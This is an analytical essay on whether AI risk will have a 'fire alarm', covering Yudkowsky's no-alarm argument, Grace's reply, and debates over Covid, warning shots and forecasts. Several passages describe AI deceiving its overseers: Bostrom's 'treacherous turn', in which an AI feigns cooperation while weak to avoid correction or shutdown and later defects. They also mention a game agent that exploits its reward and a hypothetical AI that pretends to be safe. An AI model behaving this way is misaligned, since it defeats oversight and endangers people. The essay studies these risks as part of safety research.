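Yudkowsky first argued that people should not wait just because powerful AI is far off. He borrowed an analogy from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in which astronomers detect a spaceship that will land in thirty years and people start thinking about it that day. Yudkowsky said that anyone who proposed to do nothing yet should have a schedule of what to start and when. He thought that people who had no schedule, and were not troubled by that, were just procrastinating.

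The analogy works against Ng's remark about Mars but less well against Hanson, who had a rough schedule, which was to keep a few people on the subject and build the field when the signs change. It also assumes a clear signal, since everyone can look through the telescope and the landing date is known. Yudkowsky thought AGI would have no such signal.

The alien comparison would fit AGI better if nobody could tell how far away the ship was. Yudkowsky argued that people are usually in this position shortly before a great invention. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky's point was that an expert who does not see how to do something feels much the same whether it is fifty years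 away or two, not that "fifty years" always means two.

He picked the two cases because the inventors were wrong, so they cannot show how often inventors are wrong. He acknowledged that people had also said flight was decades away when it really was. But the cases do show that even someone about to succeed can fail to realize it, which is enough to cast doubt on confident predictions that a technology will not arrive soon.

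The timing of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed group in the world knows, but almost everyone who offers an opinion knows much less. Fermi was no longer sceptical three months before the first nuclear reactor ran, because by then he knew everything about the project. To physicists outside it, fission power probably still looked fifty years off while the reactor was running in a squash court at the University of Chicago.

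AI researchers also judge the future by the difficulty of their present work. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how old the whole field's work with neural networks had to be before a single graduate student could reproduce it in a week, and the most common answer was five years. But researchers on leading projects always work on whatever is hard at the time, since nobody pays them to do what a student can do in a week. Their sense that AI is difficult will therefore never go away, so its disappearance cannot serve as a signal.

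Yudkowsky thought that most confident claims that AGI was far off were not based on any model of progress. At one conference, a panel of well-known AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One said a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other named Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that Etzioni later chose as one of his canaries. The best programs were then getting 50–60% of these right, and the panellist was confident that none would reach 80–90% in two years. Within weeks, a paper reported up to 70%. When Yudkowsky wrote, the forecast had about a year to run and had not been proved wrong.

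He argued that anyone who knows what will be impossible in ten years should easily be able to list things that will be impossible in two. The panel's silence supports him, although people answering in public, beside the head of DeepMind, have reasons to be careful that do not apply to remarks about the distant future.

His other evidence on this point is weaker. He cited a survey of 352 researchers who had presented at two leading conferences in 2015. One group gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Another group, asked when machines could do every occupation, gave 121 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that the respondents were giving socially desirable answers. But the second group had first estimated when machines could do four particular occupations, and then one they expected to take especially long. A reader of the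 essay suggested that they had simply made each answer later than the last. The gap still shows that the respondents had not thought hard about the question.

Yudkowsky argued that milestones, such as a famous victory over a human champion, were no better a signal than expert opinion, because the tasks involved tend to need less intelligence than people had thought. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task needs, and the first impressive tasks that AI masters are the ones that turn out to have a shortcut. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned less about progress in AI than about how far a narrow program could go in chess.

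DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, impressed him much more because its methods were fairly general. He changed his own views considerably, but he could not prove to anyone else that AlphaGo was a sign of AGI within ten years. Anybody could say that Go, like chess, had turned out to be easier than people thought. He concluded that the smoke would always be "arguable".

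He also collected the conditions under which prominent researchers said they would believe AGI was close. They would have to see how to build it with the tools they had, stop finding their work difficult, or be impressed by a system's intelligence in ways that still seemed magical to them, for instance in conversation. Yudkowsky thought none of these conditions would be met until AGI existed or was about to. His claim is most doubtful for conversation, because a program can seem clever to talk to and lack many other abilities.

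### Saying "later"

Yudkowsky also thought that even if a clear sign came, most of the people waiting for it would not respond well. He based this on what he called the law of continued failure. His example was a country that protects every bank account with a nine-digit password stored unencrypted. He expected such a country to fail to fix the system even after thieves stole a hundred million passwords, because a country able to respond properly to the theft would never have set up that system. He made an exception for institutions that already do nearly everything right and fail in only one or two respects, but he did not think the authorities on AI were in that condition in 2017.

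Yudkowsky illustrated this rule of thumb with an invented example and offered no count of how institutions had behaved after disasters. The rule is also hard to test, because when an institution reforms, one can say afterwards that it must have been mostly competent. One commenter on the essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood, and guessed that the drills began after fires in which children had not responded. If so, Yudkowsky's fire alarm example is itself a case of institutions learning from their failures, which counts against the rule.

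His evidence about individuals came from fundraising in MIRI's early years. People who had donated one year usually donated again the next, while people who had planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to a year later. Some did start, and some had good reasons to delay, but he came to think of "later" as a habit. He advised students who meant to give after graduation to give about $5 every three months, varying the amount and the recipient to practise deciding. He advised researchers who meant to work on AGI later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best safety scheme they could, and to publish it even though it would not be good enough.

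The donors in this pattern faced no outside change from one year to the next, so their behavior is weak evidence of what they would do after an event as large as the one the surge view assumed.

### His predictions

Yudkowsky did not hold all his forecasts with the same confidence. The table gives them with the strength he attached to each.

| Prediction | How firmly he made it |
|---|---|
| No sign short of a running AGI will be so unmistakable that everyone knows of it, agrees on it and can act without fear of worrying too early | Without qualification |
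| No undeniable, socially accepted sign will come ten, five or two years before AGI | "With confidence" |
| After each breakthrough it will still be hard to guess how many more AGI needs, until very near the end | Probable |
| Even if it becomes acceptable to say that AGI is 15 years away, others will still dispute it in the last years or months | Expected, though the details were illustrative |
| Heads of major AI research groups will still write articles against worrying about extinction, and will point to problems such as biased loan decisions | Without qualification |
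| Any general panic will have no connection with the real date, will start from something like a Hollywood film and will focus on fairly trivial dangers | Without qualification |
| People who put off safety work will put it off again after the next year's advances | Expected, with a possible exception for dramatic headlines |
| If anyone proposes a specific alarm, the next person to do so will propose a completely different one | Without qualification |

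In 2019 Hanson proposed watching for a break in the trend of job automation, and in 2020 Etzioni proposed a set of warning signs he called canaries. Both would track AI's practical achievements, but they chose different signals and have different views on what people should do when those signals appear.

Yudkowsky declined to predict how events would unfold. He described a flood of research papers in which machines solved fundamental problems faster and faster, until even sceptics began to say AGI was 15 years away, but said he had made up this scenario as a concrete example. He gave considerable weight to a simpler one, in which outsiders see little until AGI exists, just as most of the world learned of atomic weapons from the news about Hiroshima. He also allowed that new events might change how people thought about AGI, as Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and Elon Musk's tweets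 about the book had, though he could not see how they would.

Yudkowsky then considered what would follow if he was wrong. If it did become common knowledge that AGI was near and that some policy was the right response, he wrote, that policy and AI alignment would probably no longer be neglected, so "you will have waited until sadly late to help". He thus accepted the surge view's main claim, that agreement would bring plenty of people, but used it to argue against waiting, whereas others had used it to discount early work.

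The two uses are compatible. In the worked example, a year of work done before the surge counts for as much as one done after it, unless early work has a premium. Waiting loses value because the surge might not come. If the odds of a surge are even, an early year keeps 56% of its full value on average. A year from someone who starts only after the surge averages 6%, because it is worth 12% if the surge comes and nothing if it doesn't.

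### From uncertain dates to social silence

The essay makes two claims that need separate support. The first is that nobody can tell how far away AGI is, which he argues from the misjudgements of Wright and Fermi, peak knowledge, improving tools and the silent panel. The second is that people will never feel free to act together, which he argues from the smoke experiment, the donors and the law of continued failure. The argument about milestones supports both claims, since he uses it to argue that a sign would be unreliable and that people could dispute it.

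The forecasting claim depends partly on what kind of progress remains. A reader compared the wait for AGI to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up: the expected wait is twenty rolls at the start, and it is still twenty just before the final roll. The comparison fits if AGI depends on one insight that could come at any time. If AGI needs a great many small improvements, as Hanson thought, people can see how many they have made, and forecasts should become more precise as the end approaches. Yudkowsky thought it was hard even to know how many insights remained. His position is more cautious, but it does not show that few remain.

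Even if he was right and the date stays unknowable, there could still be an alarm. By his own account, fire alarms are poor evidence of fire but work anyway, because people share a convention about what to do when one sounds. An unreliable sign of AGI could work the same way if enough people agreed on it beforehand. The commenter who mentioned school drills drew roughly this conclusion, suggesting that training people to respond to a somewhat arbitrary advance might matter more than finding a clear one.

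To rule this out, Yudkowsky must also assume that no such convention will form while respected people dispute what the signs mean. That assumption was reasonable in 2017, when heads of laboratories were publishing articles against alarm and nobody with authority had proposed a threshold. But it is a claim about institutions, and the history of flight and nuclear physics is no evidence for it.

People also don't need to agree on a date before they act. Cities in earthquake zones enforce building codes without knowing when the next earthquake will come, because they agree that one is possible and that preparation is worthwhile. Similarly, agreement that AGI might be dangerous and might come within a few decades could justify a lot of safety work, even if experts still disagree about the decade. Yudkowsky would reply that the same social barrier applies to agreeing on the danger, and that people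 would argue about it as they argue about the date.

The no-alarm view implies that there will be no common knowledge, but it does not directly imply how many people will work on safety, because a minority can act while the majority does not. Barleben and O'Mahony describe experiments in which people were more likely to help when they were with members of their own group. In one, women watching footage of a man attacking a woman said they would be more willing to step in when they were among other women. A community in which worrying about AGI is normal could likewise make its members feel freer to act than they would elsewhere. The few hundred people already in the field had been acting without any alarm, and Katja Grace later argued that concern could spread without one.

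### Bostrom's reassuring record

Yudkowsky expected the evidence to be ambiguous. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed FHI, had described a worse case, in which the evidence is plentiful but misleading.

In his scenario, AI systems gradually take over more work, and the early ones have accidents. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires on civilians. Some people call for tighter control, while others call for smarter machines, which do turn out to make fewer mistakes. After years of this, everyone has concluded from experience that smarter systems are safer, and whole industries and careers depend on that belief.

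Then a team builds a system that could become far more capable than any person. They test it in an isolated environment, and it behaves cooperatively. Anyone who still objects has to argue against a long line of failed warnings and a record of improving safety. The team releases the system, and it causes a catastrophe.

A record of good behaviour can mislead people because an AI with harmful goals would have a reason to behave well while it was weak. If it misbehaved early, its developers would correct it or shut it down. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such a system becomes strong enough to stop cooperating. Until then, a safe system and a dangerous one would both behave well, so people could not tell them apart by their behaviour.

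Shah, by contrast, expected people to catch weaker systems trying to deceive them. In Bostrom's scenario, a system understands its position well enough to wait. The accidents people have learned from there were ordinary errors of judgement, so fixing them taught nobody how to detect deception. Who is right depends on whether systems start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, in which case developers should see clumsy attempts.

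Bostrom's scenario also suggests that Hanson's remedy for failed warnings, issuing fewer of them, would help less than he hoped. Later critics would have a better reputation, but developers could still cite years of accident figures to support their case.

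## The view that concern would rise gradually

In September 2021 Katja Grace of AI Impacts published *Beyond fire alarms*, a reply to Yudkowsky. She agreed with about half of his essay and tentatively accepted that people underreact to danger because they don't want to look scared. But she doubted that they were waiting for an alarm or needed one. She expected concern about AI to grow in the ordinary way, as evidence accumulates, conversations become more serious and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking up early. She was agnostic about whether AGI would have an alarm.

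### People who ignore fire alarms

Yudkowsky had assumed that real fire alarms make people feel free to leave, but Grace found many cases in which they don't. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with a smoke alarm added, the person sitting alone jumps up to investigate, but the people sitting with actors stay in the room. In another filmed experiment, people who hear a fire alarm wait for instructions, many of them growing nervous, and leave quickly once a person in a vest tells them to go.

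A fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people in 1979, all of them in the restaurant. Everyone else in the eight-floor building escaped. Grace quotes an evacuation expert who said that diners could see the smoke and hear the alarms but thought they had time to finish meals they had paid for. Grace was not sure how well the evidence supported this explanation, and she acknowledged that the alarm may have come too late.

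Grace also collected tweets about people ignoring alarms in places such as an airport and a hospital. The tweets show that people do this, but not how often, since people rarely tweet about an orderly evacuation. A reader added that some of the alarms may have been drills. The filmed rerun is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the actors had instructions to stay calm. Grace asked the professor who ran it, and he recalled that groups made up entirely of real participants were also slower than lone people, but his team never wrote up those results. This evidence supports only the modest claim that alarms do not reliably get groups moving, which the tunnel experiment also supports.

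### What a fire alarm does

If fire alarms work by creating common knowledge, there must be some fact that everyone comes to know together. Grace argued that this fact can't be that there is a fire, because there usually isn't one. It could be that the alarm is ringing, but people would still have to judge how seriously to take it, and others could still think them timid. It could be that there is some small chance of fire, such as 1%, but hardly anyone knows what chance an alarm indicates. She thought the best candidate was that it is now right to leave. But this doesn't explain how everyone came to agree on that, and she would not expect many people to join her if she went out and stood on the pavement because of an alarm at home.

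Her general objection was that common knowledge is fragile. If people sometimes ignore alarms, somebody who hears one cannot be sure that the others think it is acceptable to leave, or that the others are sure. This is a good objection to common knowledge in the strict sense, but it is weaker against a looser version of Yudkowsky's claim, in which an alarm works because most people are fairly confident that most others will think leaving is reasonable.

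Grace thought fire alarms work by waking people, making a noise nobody wants to sit through, and giving cautious people something to point to besides their own judgement. In schools and dormitories they also work through authority, because a student who stays inside will get into trouble. The people who wrote that rule did so long before any fire and far away from it, so they did not look frightened.

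Most of these mechanisms come in degrees. An alarm that gives people a slightly better excuse to leave will get slightly more of them out, even if it crosses no threshold. Grace thought there was already plenty of evidence about AI that worked this way. Someone worried about AI in 2021 could point to GPT-3, the text-writing model OpenAI had released the year before, or to a program that drew armchairs shaped like avocados. They could also cite a survey Grace had run with colleagues, in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

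The survey is evidence about people's opinions but not their actions. One reader objected that someone can give a disaster a 5% chance without considering the risk serious. Most of the researchers who gave that estimate continued their capabilities work.

### How concern spreads

Like Yudkowsky's model, Grace's starts from the social pressure that makes people less likely to act on a danger when others are watching. She thought that across a large population this pressure slows the growth of concern without stopping it. She described how a group usually reacts to something like smoke. One person casually asks whether anyone else can smell it, another agrees and sounds a little more worried, and somebody gets up to look. The group grows more or less concerned as people trade impressions. Embarrassment distorts this process, because people turn their worries into jokes and drop the subject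 if the others laugh.

Whoever acts first stakes their reputation on the danger being real. Others then think the danger is a little more likely to be real and know that everyone else has had the same thought, so acting second is less embarrassing.

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten colleagues are privately worried. The first will speak up unprompted, the second only after one other person has spoken, the third after two, and so on to the tenth, who waits for nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the second person waits for two others instead of one, the first speaks and nobody follows. If new evidence then makes each of the other nine willing to speak after one fewer person, that small change is enough for all ten to end up speaking.

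The example supports Grace against Yudkowsky, because concern spreads without common knowledge or a dramatic event. But it also shows that social pressure can stop concern from spreading, not just slow it. If being watched makes all ten people in the original group wait for one more person to speak than they otherwise would, nobody speaks. Grace's model therefore needs some people who will speak whatever others think of them, and a whole society is more likely than a small group to contain them. The example also shows that concern can rise steeply after a long quiet period, even if evidence builds up gradually.

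Grace expected sides to form once enough people had left the smoke-filled room. People on each side would approve of one another and look down on the other side. Each person mostly cares about the opinion of their own side, so those who left would no longer be embarrassed by their fear. This division makes it easier for people to join those who are concerned, but harder to get everyone concerned. She saw such sides in the arguments over climate change and Covid.

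She also doubted that fear was the real source of the embarrassment. She found it just as hard to imagine wearing a cape in public, correcting a professor's equation in front of a class, or leaving a gap in an airport queue so that everyone could move up less often. She called people "groupstruck" when other people's attention inhibits them in any way. She was also not certain that groups are wrong to react less than individuals do, since a lone person may overreact and a group has more information. Still, she guessed that the pressure against showing fear was somewhat stronger than the pressure to show it.

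### Dangers that people took up without an alarm

Grace then asked whether people had become concerned about other dangers without any single event that made concern acceptable to everyone. She described five cases besides AI.

| Danger | How concern grew, by Grace's account | Nearest thing to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | It became standard on the political left, while others went on disputing it | Many events that somebody called an alarm, none of which settled the matter |
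| Ozone depletion | Small groups worried and investigated, and several countries later banned the chemicals responsible | A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences |
| Recombinant DNA (splicing genes from different organisms) | A few scientists worried about certain experiments, and concern grew until the Asilomar conference on the subject, with other scientists opposed throughout | None that she knew of |
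| Covid | Average concern rose and fell in waves, and individuals differed enormously | None, and people never came close to agreeing |
| Nuclear weapons | She knew too little to say | The bombing of Hiroshima, though it was unclear what the right response would have been |

These cases refute the idea that people never act on a danger without an alarm, but they are poor evidence of how often or how soon people act. Grace chose dangers she happened to know something about, and she based the ozone case on a quick look at Wikipedia. Dangers that everyone ignored until it was too late might not come to mind so easily. The two clearest successes also required fairly little sacrifice. Manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and the biologists at Asilomar were regulating their own experiments. Companies that make powerful AI have much more to lose from caution.

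### Building an alarm

Grace thought people could build a fire alarm for AI, as they do for buildings. She suggested choosing measurable benchmarks before they matter, getting respected bodies to agree on what precautions to take when they are reached, and publishing how far away the benchmarks are. She argued that the measure did not need to be accurate, since dormitory fire alarms mostly go off for burnt toast.

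This was one of sixteen remedies. Several copy the features that make alarms work. A company could give one employee the job of reviewing the safety of its projects and the authority to halt them, like a fire warden. People who will not be in the room could write cautious rules in advance. Others make it easier to speak up. She recommended small discussions, because five people can discover that they are all worried more easily than five hundred can. She also recommended producing evidence that people can cite, reacting kindly to worries that sound silly, and saying in advance what would change your behaviour.

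She advised people not to start working on AI safety immediately just because there will never be an alarm. If their best guess had been that they should do nothing, learning that alarms don't exist did not make the danger any greater. She advised them instead to ask whether embarrassment was biasing their judgement and to correct for it.

A commenter replied that Grace had not refuted Yudkowsky's main point, since Yudkowsky would probably also agree that alarms are rare in nature. The commenter argued that common knowledge takes money and effort to create, so people should not expect it where nobody has invested in it, and saw this as the reason people failed to coordinate before disasters such as the Challenger explosion, Chernobyl, global warming and Covid.

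Grace and the commenter both wanted somebody to build alarms, but they disagreed about how much people will do without one. The commenter's four disasters are no fairer a sample than Grace's cases, because disasters that people prevent do not become famous. But they show that the process Grace described can be too slow to prevent a disaster. She admitted this in a footnote. She was more worried about AI than average, and she suspected that people would act together too late.

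### What Covid taught people who expected slow progress

Many people in AI safety treated the COVID-19 pandemic as a test of how institutions respond to a growing danger. During its first months, one researcher listed three supposed benefits of a gradual takeoff: institutions can learn from smaller problems, notice warning signs and agree in time that the problem is serious. The researcher argued that the pandemic had offered all three and that most institutions had wasted them. Lessons from SARS did not carry over to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's notice, but most did not stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. People were still calling the virus "just like the flu" in March 2020. The researcher therefore expected no alarm about AI even if progress was gradual.

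Rohin Shah replied that institutions had taken about two months to act, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI if progress took years. He also thought the pandemic had posed many new problems, while the causes of misbehaviour in AI would stay much the same as systems grew more capable. Another reader listed failures that involved nothing new, such as regulators obstructing testing and governments delaying lockdowns for weeks. Shah conceded that this weakened his point about new problems, but he kept his point about time.

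Paul Christiano, who in 2019 had expected concern to grow with the evidence, changed his mind somewhat. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, he published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a response to Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Christiano agreed that there might be no fire alarm. He wrote that dangerous systems could plausibly exist soon, and that there would probably be no strong consensus about this until they posed "a meaningful existential risk per year". Even if people did agree, he thought there was a good chance their response would be useless. In 2019 he had put even odds on humanity rising to the challenge, and Covid had lowered his estimate.

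He still believed in gradual progress. He thought Yudkowsky was wrong to expect AI systems to hide their abilities until they could strike, because training selects for systems that do impressive things. He therefore expected that before any system could do something catastrophic, people would have seen other systems do something slightly less impressive. He also thought researchers could study deception in advance and learn a great deal about alignment from experiments and failures.

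But people can ignore the evidence that gradual progress gives them. Christiano expected companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it until it was too late. He thought this made the problem vastly harder for institutions, though not much harder for scientists. His position was now closer to that of the commenter who had told Shah that developers would patch failures just well enough to continue. He also expected people to keep worrying about more ordinary risks, possibly until after AI systems had become an existential danger. Yudkowsky had predicted much the same about the heads of AI research groups.

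### Would a warning shot help?

A warning shot is an accident or misbehaviour by an AI system that is serious enough for people to notice but not catastrophic. People disagreed about how serious it had to be. OpenAI had trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle endlessly for points instead of finishing the race. In one forum discussion, a participant counted this as a minor warning shot because it had influenced researchers. Another replied that somebody would have to die, or lose millions of dollars, before the people who mattered took notice.

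Nate Soares of MIRI, posting as So8res, argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) that even a large warning shot would achieve little. In early 2021 he had advised effective altruists to do all they could to improve governments' handling of biological risk, as practice for AI. The obvious test was gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study them. Soares thought a ban should have been easy, because the pandemic had killed millions and he believed that only a handful of researchers really wanted the work. By October 2022 he saw almost no progress, so he did not expect governments to restrain AI, where the commercial interests are enormous and the argument that it could cause catastrophe is more abstract.

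The reply that sensible advisers would be more senior in twenty years seemed partly reasonable to him, but he thought anyone relying on governments now had to explain why those advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

Several people replied that one failure is weak evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, wrote that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one, and he put the hope of a sane response to AGI at perhaps 10%. Readers of the same post on the Effective Altruism Forum gave examples of governments acting on dangers, including work on the Y2K computer bug, asteroid tracking and the American programme to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War. One commenter had concluded from the pandemic in Britain that policy was easy to influence. Others pointed to successful bans on chemical weapons and human cloning. Somebody recalled the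 philosopher Anders Sandberg concluding that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, which makes these bans less encouraging as precedents for AI, since many people want it.

It is also unclear whether Covid was a warning shot about laboratories. The official account was that the virus came from animals, so governments that accepted it had no reason to connect the pandemic with gain-of-function research. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, replied that governments had neglected vaccines too, which protect against viruses from any source. He added that connecting a misbehaving AI system with the danger of a superintelligent one would be even harder. Another commenter expected people to find an easier explanation for the misbehavior, such as an evil chief executive.

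Four months earlier, a writer using the name lc had attacked the comparison with Covid in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster* (2022). lc shared Yudkowsky's low opinion of American government and media, but thought it was straining to be edgy to infer from the public moving on from Covid that it would also ignore an AI disaster. lc was describing a major disaster, while Soares's sceptical readers mostly had smaller events in mind.

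The safety researcher Evan Hubinger said he had never expected warning shots to produce laws. He hoped they would change the behaviour of companies that already took AI risk somewhat seriously, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Shah similarly thought a warning shot would lead to more alignment research and make it easier to persuade companies to use the results. Soares's evidence was about governments, so it does not directly show whether Hubinger and Shah were right about companies.

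Two commenters under Soares's post, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, estimated the chance that warning shots would save the world. Both stressed that their numbers were rough.

| Step | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| A warning shot happens | Under 10% | 75% |
| People respond to it well | 80% | 17.5% (50% that the safety community has a good plan, times 35% that it has the influence to carry it out) |
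| The response is enough to avert catastrophe | 70% | 5% |
| All three | Under 6% | 0.7% |

Larsen thought warning shots were unlikely but would help a great deal, while Lifland thought they were likely but would rarely change the outcome. Larsen expected the help to come from AI researchers, whom he considered easier to persuade than governments, and he expected OpenAI to shift most of its resources to alignment. Another commenter doubted this and offered to bet against it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone mentioned a prediction market on whether a prominent event would make mainstream capabilities researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028, and its price implied a 7% chance.

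A frightening event could also make things worse. It would show everyone how powerful AI is, and a government might conclude that it had to get ahead of China. One commenter thought that the American government already saw AI mainly as a competition with China.

How people respond may depend mostly on what they believed beforehand. Holly Elmore later described ChatGPT's effect on her in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. She took a machine that could talk as a warning because she had spent years working out what such an ability would imply. She wrote that most of the action had happened in her head before the event. Her account fits Grace's model, in which earlier discussion leaves some people close to acting and new evidence then prompts them to act.

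### What the gradual view predicts

Under Grace's model, concern would already have been growing before AI looked powerful to the public, and each new piece of evidence would persuade some people but not others. On the surge view, most of the growth would come later, while Yudkowsky expected people to keep putting off safety work. If Grace was right, many people and some institutions would act while others still disputed the danger, and concerned and unconcerned camps would form.

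She also predicted that social events would matter as much as technical ones. She thought Stephen Hawking's warning about AI had been more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo's victory was, because a respected person had taken responsibility for the judgement. On her view, open letters, surveys and statements by well-known scientists should make other people noticeably more willing to speak. The surge view does not depend on any of this, because it holds that mainstream institutions would respond to the technology itself.

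She never said how fast or how far concern would rise, which weakens her view. Almost any increase short of universal agreement fits it, and the example of the ten colleagues shows that even a sudden jump could. Its most distinctive claim is therefore the causal one, that early speakers make it easier for later ones to follow. If that is true, the discount on early work was too large, because it was based on the assumption that later workers would come unprompted.

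## What each view commits its holders to

Many of the predictions in this debate are compatible. For example, Shah expected developers to correct the failures they noticed, and Yudkowsky expected experts to keep disputing how near AGI was, so they could both be right. Scoring the three views therefore requires breaking them into smaller claims and checking each one.

The table sets out seven claims. "Yes" means that a view's holders must accept the claim, "no" that they must reject it, and "open" that their view is consistent with either result.

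| Claim | Surge view | No-alarm view | Gradual view | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. An advance makes AI's power plain to the public | Yes | Open | Open | Most people try it or hear about it, and change their opinion of AI | Only specialists notice |
| B. Voicing fear of catastrophe becomes respectable | Yes, by implication | No, until just before AGI | Yes, at least within one camp | Leading scientists and officials say AI could cause extinction and keep their standing | People who say so still pay for it, or say it only in private |
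| C. People come to agree on how near the danger is and what to do | Open | No | Open, though Grace expected lasting camps | Experts' dates converge, and governments settle on similar policies | Experts' dates stay decades apart, and they still dispute the remedy |
| D. Safety effort rises above its earlier trend | Yes | Open | Open, since Grace gave no rate | Staff and spending grow faster than before 2022 | They grow at the old rate or slower |
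| E. Safety effort rises relative to capabilities work | Open | Open | Open | Safety's share of AI staff or spending grows | Its share shrinks, even if its numbers grow |
| F. Developers fix the causes of failures instead of patching and redeploying | Yes, for Shah | No, as a rule | Open | A kind of failure disappears from later models once developers understand it | It returns in more capable models |
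| G. All this would happen without the early work | Yes, if its holder discounts early work | Open | No | New teams start with no people, ideas or money from the early field | Most new teams trace these back to it |

The columns simplify the views, and people who held the same view differed on some points. Gleave, for instance, would have hesitated to accept F because he doubted that researchers would become careful without outside pressure.

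F also needs a careful test. Shah told AI Impacts that people who disagreed with him would probably point to neural architecture search, in which researchers use computing power to try out designs and keep whatever seems to work. He accepted that companies could go on using biased systems while researchers worked on the bias, so a company that keeps selling a flawed model has not yet failed his test. It fails if the same kind of misbehaviour comes back in later models.

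### Agreement and effort

Yudkowsky was most confident that people would not come to agree (C). His main prediction would have held even if the number of safety researchers grew tenfold, as long as experts still argued over whether AGI was three years away or thirty. Such growth would count against his lesser prediction that people who put off safety work would keep putting it off, though he had allowed that dramatic headlines might be an exception. So a rise in safety effort (D) does not by itself refute the no-alarm view.

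The view is more open to challenge on whether people can voice their fear without embarrassment (B). Yudkowsky thought it might become acceptable to say that AGI was 10 years off, but only very shortly before the end. If respected scientists began saying such things in 2023, either he was wrong or the end is near, and nobody can tell which until AGI arrives or fails to arrive.

Grace took him to mean that people's uncertainty would stay much the same until AGI, though she was not sure she had read him correctly. If she had, another way to tell their views apart is to see whether informed people's opinions shift noticeably over several years, even if they never converge.

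### What the discount depends on

People who discounted early work needed three of the claims to be true together. Safety effort had to rise well above its trend (D), because otherwise early work would not be a small share of the total. Developers had to work on underlying causes (F), because even a thousand people writing patches would not replace the research that early workers would have done. The increase also had to happen without the early work (G), because otherwise early workers would deserve some of the credit for it.

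F strongly affects how much value early work keeps. In the worked example, an early year of work kept 12% of its value if the surge came. If only a tenth of the work done by the 10,000 later arrivals deals with causes, the useful total falls from 32,800 person-years to 5,800, and an early year keeps 69% of its value.

The discount is also weaker because it depends on all three claims being true. Someone who is 80% sure of each claim, and treats them as independent, should be only about 51% sure of all three. If the discount disappears when any one claim is false, an early year then keeps about 55% of its value on average. The claims are probably not independent, since a company that spends heavily on safety is also more likely to look for causes. This correlation would raise the 51%.

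Agreement about the danger, which is not on this list, may have to come first. In 2020 Shah wrote that any realistic plan for deploying AI safely needs some consensus among prestigious researchers that the risk is real. Safer methods have drawbacks, and a company's leaders will accept them only if they believe they must. He expected both company leaders and governments to take their opinion from senior researchers. If he is right, developers would fix causes only after a partial version of C had come true, at least among researchers.

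None of the three views includes the claim that safety work will grow faster than capabilities work (E). The discount does not require it either, because the calculation divides by the total amount of safety work and includes nothing else. The relative growth rates still affect the outcome, because if capabilities work grows faster, dangerous systems may come sooner and leave later safety workers less time.

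In November 2020, someone on LessWrong proposed a good test for E. The question was whether alignment's share of all AI research spending would rise by more than 50% in the two years after researchers caught an AI system that was pretending to be safe and had killed, or nearly killed, a few people. The proposer wanted to know whether such an event would work as a fire alarm. The threshold is clear but low, since a rise from 1% to 1.6% would meet it.

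### Why the predictions are hard to score

Hardly anyone gave a date or a number. Gleave did not say when his surge would come, and Etzioni did not say how many years would follow the first canary's collapse. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay, who helped to run surveys of machine-learning researchers, suggested asking respondents to name their personal fire alarm and the feats they were confident nobody would manage within a certain number of years, so that someone could go back to them later. Another reader wanted to ask how much warning each alarm would give. Answers collected in 2017 would have been far better evidence than the essays and interviews available instead.

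D is easy to misjudge because the field was already growing before ChatGPT. At the 28% a year that McAleese estimated, 300 technical researchers in 2022 would become about 630 in 2025 and 800 in 2026 without any effect from ChatGPT. A report that the field had doubled in the three years since ChatGPT could therefore be true even if growth had only stayed on trend.

Relabelling causes an error in the same direction. When safety becomes fashionable, companies and academics have a reason to use the word for work they already did, such as filtering offensive output or explaining a model's credit decisions. A count of people with "safety" in their job title will then rise even if nobody changes what they do. The best protection is to use one definition throughout, but a definition written in 2022 may leave out useful work that did not exist then.

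Vague predictions are also easier to defend in hindsight. Critics can fault Etzioni over his canaries more easily than they can fault Grace, who gave no rate, or Yudkowsky, since people can argue about nearly any sign. It would be unfair to mark Etzioni down for being specific. A fairer method gives little credit for a prediction that came true if its failure would have been hard to recognise.

### Forecasts that had dates

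A few people made numerical predictions before December 2022. McAleese forecast the size of the field, and others forecast grants, papers and researchers' opinions.

Forecasts of grants had the largest errors, though forecasters on Metaculus, a site that collects and scores predictions on dated questions, did well over a short period. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was a major funder of AI safety. Twenty-seven people answered Metaculus' *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area* (2021), which covered AI-risk grants for 2021. Their median forecast was $50.3 million, and the result was $64.1 million, well within the range they had given a 50% chance of containing it.

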